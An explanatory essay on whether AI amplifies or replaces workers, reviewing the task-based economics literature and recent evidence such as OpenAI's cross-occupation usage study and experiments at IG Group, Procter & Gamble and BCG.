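# Does AI amplify workers or replace them? Specialists, non-specialists and the automation of tasks

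## What does it mean for AI to amplify a worker or replace one?

The debate over AI and work is about whether AI systems mainly extend what workers can do or do the work in their place. The amplification claim is that AI will let each worker do a wider range of tasks, so that a marketer can check a contract or a nurse can make a diagnosis, while people still direct the work and specialists still ensure its quality. A convenient label for this claim is "amplified, not agentic", where "agentic" refers to AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps toward a goal with little human direction. The substitution claim is that AI will do the work itself, first in single tasks and then in whole occupations, so that employers need fewer people, or none.

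### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A task is a single piece of work, such as reviewing a contract. A job is the set of tasks that one person does, and an occupation is a category of jobs with similar tasks, such as accountant or web developer. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database lists the tasks in each occupation. A machine can be very good at one task and still be far from able to do the whole job. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) gave the example of radiologists. AI might read mammograms better than they do, but it was not very good at the twenty-six other tasks O\*NET lists for them, such as comforting a worried patient.

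Automation means a machine does a task that a person used to do. Augmentation means a machine makes a person better or faster at a task they still do. One product often does both, as when a word processor lays out the page and leaves the writing to the writer. Brynjolfsson uses "augmentation" more narrowly, for machines that let people do things they never could before, which is closer to the claim that AI amplifies workers.

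Exposure is an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. It doesn't measure actual use or job loss, so a high score is not a forecast of layoffs. The MIT labor economist David Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts taxi driving with accounting. Ride-hailing apps removed the need for expertise in taxi driving, though people still drive. Accounting software took over supporting tasks, but the work that remained still required expertise. An exposure score alone doesn't distinguish between these cases.

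Expertise here means knowledge or skill that a task requires and few people have. Both conditions affect pay. Crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median crossing guard in the US earned $33,380 and the median controller $132,250, largely because almost anyone can learn the crossing guard's job quickly.

### The task model

Most economists who study this question start from a model in which work consists of tasks, and technology changes who or what does each one. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, built an early version to explain what computers had done to jobs. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. In their model, output is

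$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} L_N^{\beta}$$

where $L_R$ is routine labor, $L_N$ is nonroutine labor, $C$ is computer capital and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. Computers simply add to routine labor, so a cheap computer is a direct rival to a bookkeeper. But more routine input of either kind makes an hour of nonroutine work more productive, so the same computer helps the manager who reads the books.

Using US data from 1960 to 1998, Autor and colleagues found that routine work declined from the 1970s on and nonroutine analytic and interactive work grew, mostly in industries that computerized fast. They estimated that these changes could explain 60 percent of the shift in demand toward college-educated workers after 1970. Almost half of that effect came from task changes within occupations that kept the same name. Counting the workers in each occupation can therefore miss much of a technology's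 effect on work.

The later version, in *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), adds tasks that did not exist before. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and marketing, and people or capital (machines and software) can do each task. Automation moves tasks from people to capital, which reduces demand for labor (the displacement effect). It also lowers costs and raises output, which increases demand for people in the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Separately, technology can create new tasks that people do better than machines, which also increases demand for labor (the reinstatement effect).

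Automation can raise or lower the total that employers pay for labor, which equals value added times labor's share of it. In the simplest case of the model, labor's share is the share of tasks that people do. Suppose automation cuts this from 60 percent to 50 percent. Total pay then falls unless value added rises by at least 20 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that the danger of a fall is greatest when the machine is only slightly better than the low-wage workers it replaces, because the displacement is large and output grows little.

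History gives some support to the view that AI will amplify workers, but no guarantee. More than six in ten US workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940, according to research cited in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026). But Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that displacement had sped up and the creation of new tasks had slowed over the three decades before their paper. It also matters whether workers lose the expert part of a job or the drudgery, a distinction that Autor and Neil Thompson have built a model around.

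The 2003 model's distinction between routine and nonroutine work assumed that programmers had to write down the rules for a task before a machine could do it. Modern AI learns from examples, so it can do many tasks whose rules nobody can state. Calling a task nonroutine therefore no longer means it is safe from automation.

### What each side has to show

The amplification claim sounds like a single prediction, but it bundles together four, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others:

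1. People use AI to attempt work outside their own specialty. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls this task crossover: using AI on a task historically associated with another occupation.
2. The results are useful, meaning good enough for someone to act on.
3. Quality still depends on specialists, who do the hard cases or the verification (checking whether a piece of work is correct and fit for use).
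4. Jobs change more than they disappear.

The more useful non-specialists' work becomes, the less specialists are needed. If a marketer's AI-assisted contract reviews are poor, lawyers still have plenty to do, but AI hasn't amplified the marketer much. If the reviews are as good as a lawyer's, the marketer has gained a great deal, but it is unclear what work is left for the lawyer. For the full claim to hold, the work must be good enough to use but still flawed or risky enough that someone with training has to take responsibility for it. There may well be a lot of work like that now, but which work qualifies will change as AI improves, and there is no guarantee that a lot of it will remain.

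The substitution claim comes in a modest form and a strong one. In the modest form, AI can reduce the number of workers an employer needs without doing anyone's whole job. If AI lets four people do the work of five, and customers don't want a quarter more of the product, the employer needs fewer people, even though AI has augmented each of the four who stay. Agriculture followed this pattern. Farms accounted for about 35 percent of US employment in 1900 and about 1 percent in 2022, even though people still needed food. The modest form doesn't imply mass unemployment, since most of the people who would once have farmed found other work.

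In the strong form of replacement, AI does every task in an occupation, including checking and directing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft have both made forecasts in this direction. According to Autor, as long as some necessary tasks require people, people are a bottleneck, and the value of their labor grows along with total output. If machines could do all tasks across the economy, human labor would only add to what the machines produce, and an hour of it would be worth the computing power it saves. People could still work, but the economy would no longer depend much on whether they did.

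The usual reply to the strong form is about reliability. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a tool meant to replace an expert has to be nearly flawless, because nobody is there to catch its mistakes, whereas a tool that assists an expert can be useful even if it makes plenty of them. This is a good argument about any particular AI system, but as a forecast it depends on a guess about how fast AI will improve. Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, guessed that AI probably would not be ready to fully automate expert work for most of the next decade. Such guesses can become outdated quickly. In 2024 Autor used driverless cars as his example of a technology that kept failing to arrive, but in February 2026 he, Acemoglu and Johnson described driverless taxi services as rolling out across US metropolitan areas.

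### Autor's case for spreading expert work

The best-known argument for amplification comes from Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*. Computers made information and calculation easy to obtain, which made the expertise of people who decide what to do with information, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, more valuable. Computers also took over the rule-following office and production work that had supported much of the middle class. Autor thinks AI could reverse this. Because AI can combine formal rules with experience, it can support judgment and so let more workers take on some of the decisions that only elite experts now make. That would raise the pay of people without elite credentials and lower the price of health care, legal services and education.

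Autor's main example is nurse practitioners in the US, and it doesn't involve AI. They are registered nurses with an additional master's degree who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only physicians used to do. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary reached $125,900. Autor credits the change mainly to institutions (new training programs, certification, and a long fight with the doctors' lobby over the rules) and gives information technology a supporting role. So the example shows that expert work can move to people with less training, but it is much weaker evidence that software can cause that shift.

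Autor adds the condition that the workers need foundational training. He imagines following a YouTube video to replace the fuse box in his nineteenth-century house. Sooner or later his fuse box turns out to differ from the one in the video, and he risks a shock or a fire. An electrician could still use the video despite the difference. Similarly, Autor thinks an experienced medical worker might use AI to learn to use an unfamiliar catheter, but AI will not in general let untrained people carry out high-stakes procedures. He presents all of this as what is possible if people use AI well, and says it is "not a forecast".

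This makes Autor's argument narrower than the amplification claim as people often state it. A nurse practitioner has years of training relevant to a physician's work, while a marketer reading a contract has no comparable training in law. In most of the early experiments he cites, programmers, business writers and customer service agents used AI on tasks from their own line of work. The gains went to weaker or newer workers within a field, and expecting the same for people from outside it requires a further assumption. His condition does allow for untrained people using AI on low-stakes work, where a mistake does little harm.

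### Whose job?

In "The Turing Trap", Brynjolfsson argues that when AI imitates what people already do, it becomes a substitute for them, and workers lose economic and political bargaining power to whoever controls the technology. When AI lets people do new things, he argues, they stay indispensable and can insist on a share of the gains. He thinks engineers, executives and policymakers all have too much incentive to favor imitation. The title refers to the Turing test of whether a machine can pass for a human, and the trap is an economy in which most people depend on the owners of the machines and have no leverage to change that.

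Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, reply that the distinction between imitating and augmenting does not determine who gains, because workers differ: "One worker's automation is another's augmentation." In their model, making a product takes two tasks, one that requires a scarce skill and one that anyone can do. Before AI, firms hire only specialists, who do both tasks, and everyone else works elsewhere for lower wages. Once AI automates the skilled task, firms can hire anyone to do the other.

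Suppose one worker in three is a specialist earning 1.0, and the rest earn 0.6 outside the industry. AI then lets everyone work in the industry, where each worker brings in 0.84, after the costs of the AI and of splitting up the tasks, and receives all of it. The specialists lose 16 percent, the others gain 40 percent, and workers' total income rises. In this example, an AI designed purely to replace a human skill helps most of the workers. If everyone were already a specialist, there would be no non-specialists to enter the industry, and wages could fall.

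London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorizing the city's streets. Digital maps replaced that skill and the drivers' wages fell, while navigation and dispatch apps let almost anyone with a car do similar work. The US had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018; by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone. But the model depends on people still doing the common task, in this case driving, and a driverless taxi automates that too. Agrawal and colleagues also leave open whether their cases are typical and whether the owners of AI will keep the gains.

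Acemoglu and colleagues call tools of this kind "expertise-leveling" because they let one group of workers do what previously required another group's expertise. A pulse oximeter, for example, lets a medical technician read a patient's blood oxygen without a blood draw, a laboratory, or a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. Acemoglu and colleagues don't count such tools as clearly good for workers, since newcomers can gain at incumbents' expense. They count only technologies that create new tasks as clearly good. Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, objects that education levels expertise too. Universal schooling ended the premium that scribes could charge, yet nobody concludes that schooling is bad for workers. Both sides agree on who wins and who loses, but Gans gives less weight to the incumbents' scarcity. That seems reasonable for workers as a whole, though it doesn't help individual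 incumbents who lose out, such as a taxi driver.

### Ten contracts

At a hypothetical company, a lawyer works 40 hours a week and spends 20 of them reviewing ten routine contracts, at two hours each. The company gives its marketer an AI tool. The marketer now reviews eight of the contracts and sends the lawyer the two with unusual clauses.

If the eight reviews are sound, AI has amplified the marketer, who now does work that used to need a lawyer. The lawyer has lost 16 hours of work. To the lawyer this is substitution, even though no AI agent has taken anyone's job and a person still handles every contract.

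The effect on the lawyer's job depends on how much other legal work the company has. If it has been putting off 16 hours a week of negotiations, disputes and compliance work, the job stays full-time and probably gets more interesting. If it has no such backlog, the job shrinks to 24 hours a week, and a company with five such lawyers could manage with three. Faster reviews might also lead the company to sign more contracts, but if the lawyer still sees only two in ten, the volume would have to rise fivefold, to fifty a week, for contract review alone to fill the lost hours.

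Counting contracts can also be misleading. Suppose the two unusual contracts always took five hours each and the eight easy ones an hour and a quarter each. The marketer now does 80 percent of the reviews, but the lawyer has lost only 10 of the original 20 hours of work, and would lose fewer if the company wanted a lawyer to spot-check the marketer's reviews.

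## Do people use AI for work outside their own occupation?

People often ask AI for help with tasks from other occupations. *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI paper by Chin and Richmond (2026), classified more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages and found that 16.8 percent concerned a task historically associated with an occupation other than the sender's. Leaving out tasks that many occupations share, such as writing emails, raises the figure to 43.5 percent. It is much less clear how much of this work is new to the people asking, because a designer who asks ChatGPT for help with a flyer may have been making flyers for years. The 43.5 percent figure also depends heavily on how Chin and Richmond sorted the messages.

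### How OpenAI sorted the messages

The senders are US users from eight occupation groups: marketing, sales, engineering, design, finance, law, human resources and customer experience. OpenAI knew their occupations because they had given a department or role when they signed up for ChatGPT Business, a version for workplaces. But the messages come from their individual ChatGPT accounts. The sample contains too many odd jobs if people do their core work in the company's account and odd jobs in their own, but the study doesn't show whether they do.

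Chin and Richmond had a language model do the classification, so that nobody read the messages. It works like this:

1. The model picks the O\*NET activity that best matches the message, using up to nine earlier messages in the conversation as context. It first chooses a broad activity and then a more detailed one, either from within the broad activity or from one of the five other broad activities with the most similar titles. Each message gets one activity, even if it contains several tasks.
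2. Separately, Chin and Richmond draw a boundary around each occupation group. They map the group to specific occupations, weighted by employment, and list the detailed activities that O\*NET links to those occupations. An activity is inside the boundary if it is on the list, or if its title is close enough in meaning to one that is.
3. A message is "generic" if its activity resembles the traditional work of a majority of the occupation groups. Any other message is "within occupation" if its activity falls inside the sender's boundary, and "cross-occupation" if it doesn't.

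"Close enough" has a numerical definition. A model turns each title into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that titles with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists $a$ and $b$ is

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

which equals 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. Chin and Richmond set the cut-off at 0.80.

Suppose a marketer asks ChatGPT why a web page won't load. The model would probably match the message to "troubleshoot issues with computer applications or systems", which is closest to engineering, so the message would count as cross-occupation. The same question from an engineer would count as within occupation, and a request to polish an email would count as generic no matter who sent it.

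Chin and Richmond also made some corrections by hand, such as classing the editing of written materials as generic. They dropped occupation-specific messages that belonged to none of the eight groups, such as those about healthcare work. Dropping these messages probably lowers the measured crossover a little, because they involve tasks outside all eight occupations.

In the resulting sample, 61.5 percent of messages were generic, 21.8 percent were within occupation and 16.8 percent were cross-occupation. The headline figure is the last of these as a share of the last two:

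$$\frac{16.8}{21.8 + 16.8} \approx 43.5\%$$

Across the eight groups, this share ranged from 28 to 77 percent. It was highest for customer experience workers (77 percent), designers (75 percent) and human resources workers (69 percent), followed by legal workers (56 percent) and marketers (53 percent). Engineers, finance workers and salespeople mostly used AI for work in their own occupations.

### Which tasks travel

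Workers in some occupations use AI for many tasks outside their own field, while other occupations have tasks that workers in many other fields use AI to do. Chin and Richmond measured both patterns, this time including generic messages in the total.

| Occupation group | Share of the group's messages about other occupations' tasks | Average share of other groups' messages about this group's tasks |
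| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | 35.2% | 1.7% |
| Marketing | 24.3% | 8.9% |
| Engineering | 18.5% | 7.4% |

Designers use AI for other occupations' tasks the most, but few workers in other occupations use it for design tasks. Marketing and engineering tasks together make up more than half of designers' occupation-specific messages. Marketing tasks also make up about 28 percent of occupation-specific messages from salespeople and 26 percent from customer experience workers. Engineering tasks make up 20 to 22 percent of those from customer experience and finance workers.

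Most of the work that Chin and Richmond describe people doing outside their own occupation sounds fairly ordinary. A quarter of the marketing-related messages from people outside marketing are about promotional materials, such as ads, social media posts, flyers and product sheets. Calculating financial data is among the three most common finance tasks in every group outside finance, and troubleshooting computer applications is among the three most common engineering tasks in every group outside engineering. The most widespread legal task is communicating with government agencies, which often doesn't need a lawyer and ranks in the top three in all seven groups outside law.

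This fits the low-stakes half of Autor's argument, in which untrained people use AI where a mistake does little harm. It is weaker evidence on whether people use AI for work that normally needs years of training. OpenAI's summary, *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026), gives the example of a small-business owner who reviews a contract, but the study does not measure how difficult or risky each request was.

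### What the 43.5 percent depends on

The generic label matters most, because it removes more than three-fifths of the messages before the calculation starts. If a stricter definition moved 10 percentage points of the sample out of the generic category, the headline figure would fall to about 35 percent if all those messages were within the sender's occupation, or rise to about 55 percent if all were cross-occupation. Neither is a realistic estimate, but they show how much the definition could change the result.

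The majority rule also creates a sharp cutoff. An activity that is common in slightly more than half of the occupation groups counts as generic, so nobody crosses a boundary by asking about it. If it is common in slightly fewer than half, it counts as occupation-specific, and everyone in the remaining groups crosses a boundary when they ask about it. Models may also apply such categories poorly. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that measures built from chat logs tend to put too many chats into generic activities.

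The 0.80 cut-off determines how far an occupation extends beyond the activities that O\*NET lists for it. A higher cut-off would shrink each occupation and turn some within-occupation messages into crossover, while a lower one would do the reverse. If 5 percentage points of the sample were cross-occupation messages that narrowly missed the cut-off, counting them as within-occupation would reduce the headline crossover share from 43.5 to about 31 percent. Chin and Richmond give no results for other cut-offs, so the number of messages near the cut-off is unknown. If they used the same cut-off to decide what "resembles" a majority of occupations, changing it would also alter the generic category, and the crossover share could rise or fall.

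Similar titles may also be the wrong test, because activities that sound alike can need very different training, and the same person may have always done activities that sound different.

The amount of crossover the study finds seems to depend on how it assigns activities to occupations. Chin and Richmond report that crossover makes up between 11 and 30 percent of all messages in each of the eight groups, yet their figure for designers in the table above is 35.2 percent. They probably used two rules. For the range, they counted an activity as a designer's own work if it fell anywhere inside the design boundary, even if it also belonged to marketing. For the table, they assigned each activity to the single occupation it fit best. Making a marketing graphic could be design work under the first rule and marketing work under the second.

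Counting messages also gives extra weight to tasks that take a lot of back and forth. If a marketer writes three ads with one message each and then spends twelve messages fixing a broken web page, only one task in four is outside the marketer's occupation, but 80 percent of the messages are. People may well need more messages for unfamiliar work, in which case the share of messages outside their occupation overstates the share of tasks.

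None of this casts doubt on the basic finding. Even if all generic work counts as part of the user's own occupation, about one message in six is about something else. But the "nearly half" figure depends on the categories used, and it doesn't mean that people spend half their working day on tasks outside their occupation.

### Is the crossover new?

O\*NET describes how occupations have historically divided up work, which may differ from what a given person did last year. The only marketer in a five-person company may have been fixing its website since long before ChatGPT. In the study, that marketer looks identical to one who used to wait for a developer and now doesn't. Axios, in *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows*, reported this caution from the researchers, alongside a bolder statement from OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, that job boundaries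 are "likely already becoming more flexible due to AI". He may be right, but showing it would require a record of what the same people did before they had AI.

The closest thing to evidence that people use AI to fill in for missing specialists is a comparison of workspaces by size, measured by the number of ChatGPT seats. Among users in the middle half by message volume, 18.9 percent of messages were cross-occupation in workspaces with 2 to 5 seats, against 16.3 percent in those with 101 or more. Chin and Richmond suggest that people in small organizations turn to AI when there is no specialist to ask. This is plausible, but people in small organizations have always had to do work outside their occupation, and that alone could produce the difference. The comparison also doesn't adjust for industry or occupation, and a company may buy fewer seats than it has employees. Among the heaviest users,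 the cross-occupation share doesn't decline steadily as workspaces get larger.

People who ask AI for help with a task may not go on to do it. Chin and Richmond also don't observe whether anyone used the output, how good it was, whether it saved time, or whether a specialist reviewed it. They write that specialists may "remain critical for expert-level judgment and review", which is a reasonable guess, but their data can't support or refute it.

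OpenAI's follow-up, *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), covers more than 1.5 million messages from April to July 2026 and examines whether people return to these tasks. According to *OpenAI最新研究* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, someone who had used AI for a particular cross-occupation task in one month had a 23.6 percent chance of using it for that task again the next month, compared with 8.4 percent for similar workers with no record of the task in the previous month.

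OpenAI also followed about 6,200 workers over the four months. Cross-occupation tasks that they had already tried made up 13.1 percent of their AI work activity in April, 20.5 percent in May, 24.0 percent in June and 25.9 percent in July. This share would tend to rise even if the workers' behavior stayed the same, because the longer they are followed, the more tasks they will have tried before. The monthly increases also shrank (7.4 points, then 3.5, then 1.9), as one would expect if this effect explains a good part of the rise.

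According to 财联社, cross-occupation prompts were on average 20 characters shorter than prompts about the user's own work, and more often supplied examples and background. They also included slightly more requests to check something. OpenAI's researchers interpret this as a sign that users are borrowing expertise, because they describe the situation and ask ChatGPT to deal with it rather than teach them the skill. If that's right, a marketer who reviews contracts with AI for a year may not learn much contract law.

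### People who hand work to an agent

Chatbots mostly answer questions, whereas an agent can return a finished spreadsheet or website. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang et al., 2026) compares two products from the AI company Perplexity, Search, which gives answers with citations, and Computer, which is an agent. The comparison covers 8,000 people who used both products between late February and late May 2026, with 1,000 from each of eight occupation clusters.

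On average, 59 percent of Computer queries fell outside the user's main occupation, compared with 50 percent of Search queries. The gap was 19 percentage points for people in management, 13 in digital technology, 12 in arts and design and 10 in healthcare, but only 2 in public service and 1 in finance. When people used Search outside their own field, their queries were most often about digital technology, whatever their occupation. Their Computer queries covered a wider range of fields. Technology users, for example, asked about finance (12 percent) and marketing (11 percent). Yang and colleagues think people use Search to look up technical facts near their own field and Computer to delegate work that would normally need a specialist.

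These percentages are not comparable with OpenAI's, mainly because Perplexity did not know people's occupations, so Yang and colleagues inferred them from the subject each person searched for most. A teacher who spends the spring reading about a parent's illness could be classified as a healthcare worker, and her queries about lesson plans would then count as work outside her occupation. Among people whose main subject was education, 12 percent of Computer queries were about healthcare, more than any other outside field, and it's hard to know how many of those were for work.

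The method may also produce some of the 9-point gap between the products. Because a person's "occupation" is whatever field they search about most, their Search queries are more likely to fall within it than their Computer queries. Someone who searches mainly about marketing but uses Computer mainly to build financial models would count as a marketer using Computer for work outside their occupation. If occupation were based on Computer queries instead, the same person would count as a finance worker, and their marketing searches would be the work outside their occupation. The two products' queries also went through different classification procedures. Yang, in an article also titled *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, argues that the gaps are too large for classification noise alone to explain, but the main worry here is bias, which would push the result in one direction.

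A separate comparison of 5,000 queries from each product doesn't rely on guessing users' occupations. Half of the Computer queries were requests for something new, such as code, a report or a design, compared with 26 percent of the Search queries. And 51 percent of Computer queries required real knowledge of at least three fields, compared with 17 percent for Search. A dashboard for financial models, for instance, takes design, mathematics and accounting, and might previously have required several people. These results suggest that people ask agents for whole pieces of work that span specialties, though the users were early adopters and most workers may not use agents the same way.

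Yang and colleagues also report that 23 percent of Computer queries involved an O\*NET task that never appeared in the same people's Search queries. This is weaker evidence that agents open up new work, because many tasks would be missing from the Search sample by chance. O\*NET has 18,796 tasks, and 5,000 Search queries averaging 2.38 tasks each could cover at most about 11,900 of them.

### Work that used to go to a colleague

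Survey respondents can report who previously did a task, information that chat logs leave out. For Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026 about ten common work tasks drawn from O\*NET. The respondents came from a panel that Ipsos recruits by randomly sampling addresses, so the results should represent US workers much better than the customers of one AI company do. Ipsos (2026) gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points.

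One in five respondents said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was analyzing data (7.1 percent of respondents), followed by reading work documents (5.7 percent) and maintaining records (5.3 percent). One in five is fairly large for a share of all employed adults, including those who don't use AI at work.

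The survey doesn't measure task crossover, though, because the coworker who used to analyze the data might have been a specialist in another department or a junior colleague in the same occupation. It does capture the other side of the ten contracts, which is work that no longer goes to the person who used to do it. It doesn't show whether that person then had too little to do or got on with a backlog, and Epoch AI notes that replacing someone on a task need not mean displacing them from a job.

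AI more often does part of a task than all of it. Among people who do a given task, the share who used AI for it ranged from 25 percent for maintaining records to 57 percent for designing computer systems or software. For analyzing data, it was 46 percent. AI did most or all of the task for 10 percent of people who design systems or software, and for less than 7 percent of people who do each of the other nine tasks. Workers reported saving time on 37 percent of tasks where AI helped with part of the work and on 53 percent of tasks where it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, perhaps because some people used AI to do them more thoroughly.

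Respondents used 66 percent of AI outputs with minor edits or none, and heavily reworked or mostly redid only 5 percent. This suggests they found the work usable, but Epoch AI points out that the amount of editing isn't a direct measure of quality. Someone working outside their own field may leave a mistake in because they don't recognize it.

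## How good is a non-specialist's work with AI?

With AI, people working outside their own field sometimes match specialists and sometimes fall well short. They do best when they know the subject and lack only the technique, or when they can easily tell whether the result is right. Most of the controlled experiments date from 2024 and used models much weaker than today's, so the exact scores are out of date. The reasons people fell short are probably less dated, since some of them also appear in studies from 2026.

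### Writing articles at IG

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at IG Group, a British online trading company whose web analysts write investing articles for its website. The researchers had 78 IG employees plan and write such an article. Twelve were web analysts, 26 were marketing specialists who understood the analysts' work but didn't write articles themselves, and 40 were software developers and data scientists. The researchers chose at random who could use a generative AI tool built for IG.

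According to Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026), IG executives rated the results from 1 to 5. These were the average scores:

| Group | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Developers and data scientists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

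With AI, the marketers and the developers and data scientists planned articles about as well as the analysts, and both groups did better than analysts who had no AI. When writing the article with AI, the marketers scored about as well as the analysts, but the developers and data scientists scored about 13 percent lower. Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point where AI stops closing the gap the "GenAI wall".

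AI did not improve the quality of the articles the technical staff wrote. They averaged 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without it, according to Harvard Business Review. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) gives the score with AI as 3.42, which is the figure used in the table, but the discrepancy is too small to matter. AI did save time, which is still worth something to a company when the articles are equally good. Across all participants, average planning time fell from 63 minutes to 23, and average writing time from 87 minutes to 22.

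The groups were small. If half of the twelve analysts had AI, their score of 3.96 is an average over six people, and the study could easily have missed a real difference of a few tenths of a point between analysts and marketers. The evidence for a gap between the marketers and the technical staff comes from more people, so it is stronger than the evidence that the marketers caught up with the analysts.

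### Why outlines were easier than articles

An outline for an article on IG's website lists headings, keywords and key points, and follows a template. Someone who has never written one can still tell whether a suggested heading is reasonable. Writing the article takes many small decisions that no template covers, about tone, emphasis and what will appeal to a customer.

The technical staff often made the AI's drafts worse. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that the staff treated the articles like technical documentation. They removed "marketing spin" and calls to action, and cut articles below the best length for search engines. One data scientist, who had never written such an article, said he "added random stuff" to make it sound more like marketing.

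Bojinov, who also worked on the experiment, gave a slightly different explanation to Charter, a workplace publication. He said that people who don't understand an area are "just performing at the baseline of the model", because they can't improve its output. But someone who edits a good draft badly ends up below that baseline. Both probably happened, since Harvard Business Review reports that many of the technical staff copied and pasted the AI's text.

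These scores could support either the substitution claim or the amplification claim, depending on how an unedited draft would have scored, which we don't know. If it would have scored 3.9, the marketers added almost nothing, their knowledge showed mainly in leaving the draft alone, and IG could have published it without them, which supports substitution. If it would have scored 3.4, the marketers improved it by half a point and IG needed someone who knew marketing, which supports amplification.

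"Quality" here also means fitting IG's idea of a good marketing article. One participant cut text because he preferred "clear and direct" articles, and some of IG's readers might have agreed with him.

### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

A larger experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble also found that AI helps people come up with ideas outside their specialty. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) first reported on 776 professionals, and its published version covers 791. The participants each spent a day between May and July 2024 developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one research and development (R&D) specialist and one commercial specialist. Some individuals and some pairs had a tool based on GPT-4. Experts who didn't know who had used AI rated the proposals from 1 to 10.

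Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are), individuals with AI 0.37 and pairs with AI 0.39. So one person with AI did about as well as a pair drawn from two departments. Without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff market-focused ones. With AI this difference disappeared, and the more technical ideas were no better or worse than the others.

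The experiment also compared employees who regularly work on new products with employees who rarely do. Inexperienced employees working alone with AI did as well as pairs that included an experienced person, and *The Cybernetic Teammate* concludes that AI can substitute for an experienced colleague's expertise. But the two groups scored almost the same when working alone without AI, with averages of −0.009 standard deviations for the inexperienced and 0.010 for the experienced, so there was hardly any expertise gap for AI to close. AI added 0.32 for the inexperienced and 0.43 for the experienced, a difference that could easily be chance. This is good evidence that AI helps people with little experience of a task, but not that it makes up for the missing experience.

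The raters also judged written proposals, not products that had been made and sold. Individuals with AI wrote more than twice as much as those without it, and the raters may have given some credit for fuller proposals.

People using AI seem to have found it harder to judge ideas than to produce them. Everyone wrote five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, and people with AI did so about 37 percent of the time. People with AI still chose better ideas on average, because all their ideas were better.

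### Consultants doing data science

In spring 2024, the consulting firm BCG tested a bigger jump between jobs by asking its consultants to do the work of data scientists. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues analyzed the results of 487 consultants. Of these, 260 had GPT-4 and a short training in using it for technical problems, while the rest had training in using Google and programming websites. Each consultant did two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each. For comparison, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI.

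| Task | Consultants without AI | Consultants with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean and combine two sales datasets in Python and find the top five customers | 63 points below data scientists | 14 points below |
| Correct a flawed statistical analysis and interpret results | 32 points below | 12 points below |
| Build a model of how predictable football matches are | 43 points below | 26 points below |

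The football scores use a different measure of error, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The coding task was the only one where the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. By BCG's own account, consultants who had never written code reached 84 percent of the data scientists' score on that task with AI, and 29 percent without it.

These coding scores give partial credit for each of ten steps, but the final answer was correct only if all ten were right. Of the 167 consultants who submitted the coding task with AI, five got a perfect score, and none of those without AI did. The data scientists may have made mistakes too, since the benchmark is their average score, not a perfect one. But a manager who asks for the company's top five customers needs the right five, so a consultant who gets most of the steps right may not have produced anything useful.

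The comparison also favors the consultants, because the data scientists had no AI. At IG, developers and data scientists with AI made better outlines than web analysts without it, but not better than web analysts with it. In an ordinary office the specialists have AI too, so the gap between them and non-specialists may be larger than in the BCG comparison.

BCG points out that most of the consultants were used to cleaning data with other software, so they knew what correct output should look like even if they had never used Python. They had less knowledge to draw on when modeling football matches. GPT-4 was likely to misunderstand that task if someone pasted it in whole, and BCG found that access to AI misled some consultants.

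Consultants who could already code came within 5 points of the data scientists on both the coding task and the statistics task, even though the statistics task involved no coding. BCG suggests that coding teaches people to break a problem into parts they can check. An equally possible explanation is that people who are comfortable with numbers are more likely to learn to code.

### What the consultants kept

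The consultants didn't retain any measurable skill. When everyone later answered five technical questions without AI, those who had used GPT-4 did no better than those who hadn't, and those who had done the coding task did no better on coding questions than those who hadn't. Wiles and colleagues therefore compare AI to an exoskeleton, which makes the wearer stronger only while it is on. But the consultants had only 90 minutes per task and didn't know a test was coming, so the result doesn't rule out learning over months of practice. Other trials of skill formation address that possibility more directly.

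Using GPT-4 also made people worse at judging what it could do. For problems it couldn't solve, consultants who had used it estimated its chance of answering correctly to be 5 to 10 percentage points higher than consultants who hadn't.

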